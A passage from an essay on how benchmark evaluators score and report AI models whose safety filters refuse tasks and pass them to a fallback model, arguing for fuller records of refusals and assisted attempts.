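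Vals AI's reports on individual models come closest to this record, and they have improved. In June, Vals AI named the tests that the fallback had mainly affected. When Vals AI (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 in July, it gave two scores on each of several benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, Opus 5 scored 84.64% with Opus 4.8 as its fallback and 81.27% with assisted attempts counted as failures. By September, the report on Fable 5.1 also included the number of assisted attempts for two tests.

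Those counts affect the answered-only score. The two Opus 5 scores show that Opus 4.8 helped with nine successful attempts, but not how many unsuccessful ones it took part in. Opus 5's answered-only score was 84.1% if there were none, and 91.6% if Opus 4.8 took part in 30 attempts altogether. Vals AI also noted that fallbacks on two other tests, Finance Agent v2 and CyberBench, hadn't changed the published scores. There could still have been many refusals on those tests, because a fallback model that gets every refused task wrong adds nothing to the score.

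The company's leaderboards omit most of this information. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists each entry's model, software, score, cost, tokens and time, but has no column for fallbacks. Fable 5.1 is fourth with 85.02%, but it would tie with the models in 11th and 12th place if its refusals counted as zero. Opus 5, in fifth place, would also drop under that rule, so applying the rule only to Fable 5.1 would be unfair.

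Even first place on the main index may depend on the scoring rule. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on 25 November with 70.06%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 69.45% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 69.23%. In September, counting assisted tasks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's index score by 1.02 points. A similar loss would put Fable 5.2 behind Gemini 4 Neon. Both the index and the model have changed since September, so the actual loss could be larger or smaller, and readers can't calculate it from the leaderboard.

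An evaluator can also omit the labels when it quotes its own scores. Vals AI's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) placed that model third on the index, behind Fable 5 (75.15%) and Opus 4.8 (70.36%). The sentence giving this ranking didn't mention that Opus 4.8 had supplied some of Fable 5's answers. The results table on the Fable 5.1 page appears to mix the two rules. Its SRE Bench score, 22.90%, counts fallback answers, while another score, 5.83%, matches the legal benchmark's result with assisted tasks counted as failures.

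A written policy would help prevent this. In mid-November 2026, five months after Vals AI began rescoring fallback answers, its general methodology page still had no rule for refusals or fallbacks, though it explained in detail how the company calculates error bars. Fable 5.1's SRE Bench score of 22.90% has a standard error of 2.60 points, which covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks. Changing how refusals count moves the score by 12.21 points, and the standard error does not cover that effect.

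Artificial Analysis at least mentions the fallback in its label for Fable 5. It also publishes its retry limit, which the Vals AI reports omit. But that limit applies to API failures, and Anthropic's API returns refusals as successful replies. The number of attempts a refused question gets therefore depends on how Artificial Analysis's software classifies the refusal.

The research organisation Epoch AI has a harder problem because it combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. It fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark's results, which gives the expected score for a model at each level of the index. This works best if a model that is strong on one test is usually strong on the others. A filter breaks that pattern. With refusals counted as zero, Fable 5's 55.56% on GPQA Diamond would resemble the score of a much weaker model, while its mathematics scores were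 among the best at the time.

The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Epoch AI measured 87% for Fable 5 on the lower tiers and 88% on the hardest. Epoch used its standard software and maximum reasoning effort, but those settings don't establish whether a fallback was on. A fallback probably matters little for pure mathematics, which is far from the subjects the filters cover, but it could greatly affect any biology or chemistry scores that go into the index. Epoch's page for Opus 4.8 gives one figure per benchmark. If Fable 5's results were presented the same way, readers would need a note to know which scoring rule had produced them.

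Details can also get lost when results are republished. Doroshenko's June newsletter collected records from several public leaderboards, and the entries that appear to be for Fable 5 list it as "Claude Fable 5", "Claude Fable" or "Claude 5". Records that don't preserve the model's full name are unlikely to preserve a note about its fallback model. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, suggested printing the percentage of tasks that hit a safeguard beside each benchmark score.

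### Shared reporting formats

Evaluators can base such a record on the common formats that researchers have been developing for benchmark results. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a standard file format and a public collection of results in that format. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, each file records who produced the result, which model they tested, the settings they used and how to interpret the score. Evaluators can also add the model's output for each question.

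The format doesn't yet handle fallback models well. In *Review summary*, a collection of comments on the format from EvalEval, the research coalition behind it, one reviewer asked how to submit results when a system passes work from one model to another. The reply was that support for several models was planned for a later, more modular version. Until then, an evaluator has to file the work of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 under one model or explain the combination elsewhere. The format also requires the time a result was retrieved but makes the time of the evaluation optional, even though the evaluation time is more useful for a model whose filters change.

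EvalEval also runs a site of Evaluation Cards, which summarise how well each result is documented. It asks evaluators to disclose the reasoning budget, the testing software and its version, the number of attempts, and several other settings. The list doesn't include refusals or fallback models, so an evaluator could disclose everything on it and still leave readers unable to tell which model wrote the answers.

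Broader guidance supports including these details. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI policy research, advises policymakers to check whether a claim about a model matches what the evaluator actually tested. For a claim about Fable 5, the tested system includes the filters and the fallback model. The draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology offers best practices for benchmark testing, but it is also advisory, so an evaluator who leaves out the refusal rate breaks no rule.

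### The cost of reporting more

One objection to a fuller record is that it takes more work and gives readers a less useful result. Evaluators already spend thousands of dollars testing a single model, and testing it with the fallback on, with the fallback off and with the filters disabled could triple that cost. Readers would then have three scores for each model and three conflicting rankings, when most of them consult a leaderboard to find out which model is best.

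Producing this record adds little cost, because most of it comes from counting results from existing runs. Vals AI got both of its Terminal-Bench scores for Fable 5.1 by scoring the same attempts in two ways. An evaluator who ran the model without a fallback would need to send only the refused tasks to a second model. Vals AI's leaderboard lists an average cost per test of $3.07 for Fable 5.1 and $0.89 for Opus 5. If those figures are per attempt, the whole run cost about $820, and rerunning the 23 affected attempts from the start with Opus 5 would add about $20.

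Long tasks are the exception, because the evaluator would have to rerun the full test to learn exactly how the released model would do without a fallback, including how often it would recover after a refusal. The minimum record doesn't require this. The evaluator can report the assisted attempts as failures, as Vals AI does, and say that this is an approximation. The record also doesn't require a test with the filters off, which most evaluators couldn't arrange, only a statement of whether such a score exists.

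Record-keeping also takes time, but software can do much of it. The Every Eval Ever project has a tool that converts logs from three widely used testing programs, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. IBM Research notes that contributors may leave fields blank. A partly filled record is still useful, because readers can see from a blank next to "refusals by category" that this information is missing.

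The complaint about rankings is stronger. People do want a single ranking, and publishing three scores also lets each developer quote its highest. The best remedy is for the evaluator to keep one ranking, choose its rule before testing any models, and apply that rule to all of them. The four counts can go in the row beneath each score. Developers could still quote a flattering number, but anyone could check it against those counts.

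For most results, the extra numbers would add little. Counting assisted tasks as failures changed Opus 5's score on the academic exam MMLU Pro from 91.59% to 91.58%, so a note that refusals made no material difference would be enough. The full record is worth including when the scores differ by more than the margin of error, or by enough to change the ranking.

A score can become outdated whenever a developer adjusts a filter, and no evaluator can repeat every test each time. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's, and that it is still working on them. A small check can show whether an old score needs replacing. After a developer loosens a filter, the evaluator can resend the tasks the model previously refused. If the developer tightened the filter instead, as Anthropic did in July,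 the evaluator should resend a sample of the tasks the model previously answered.
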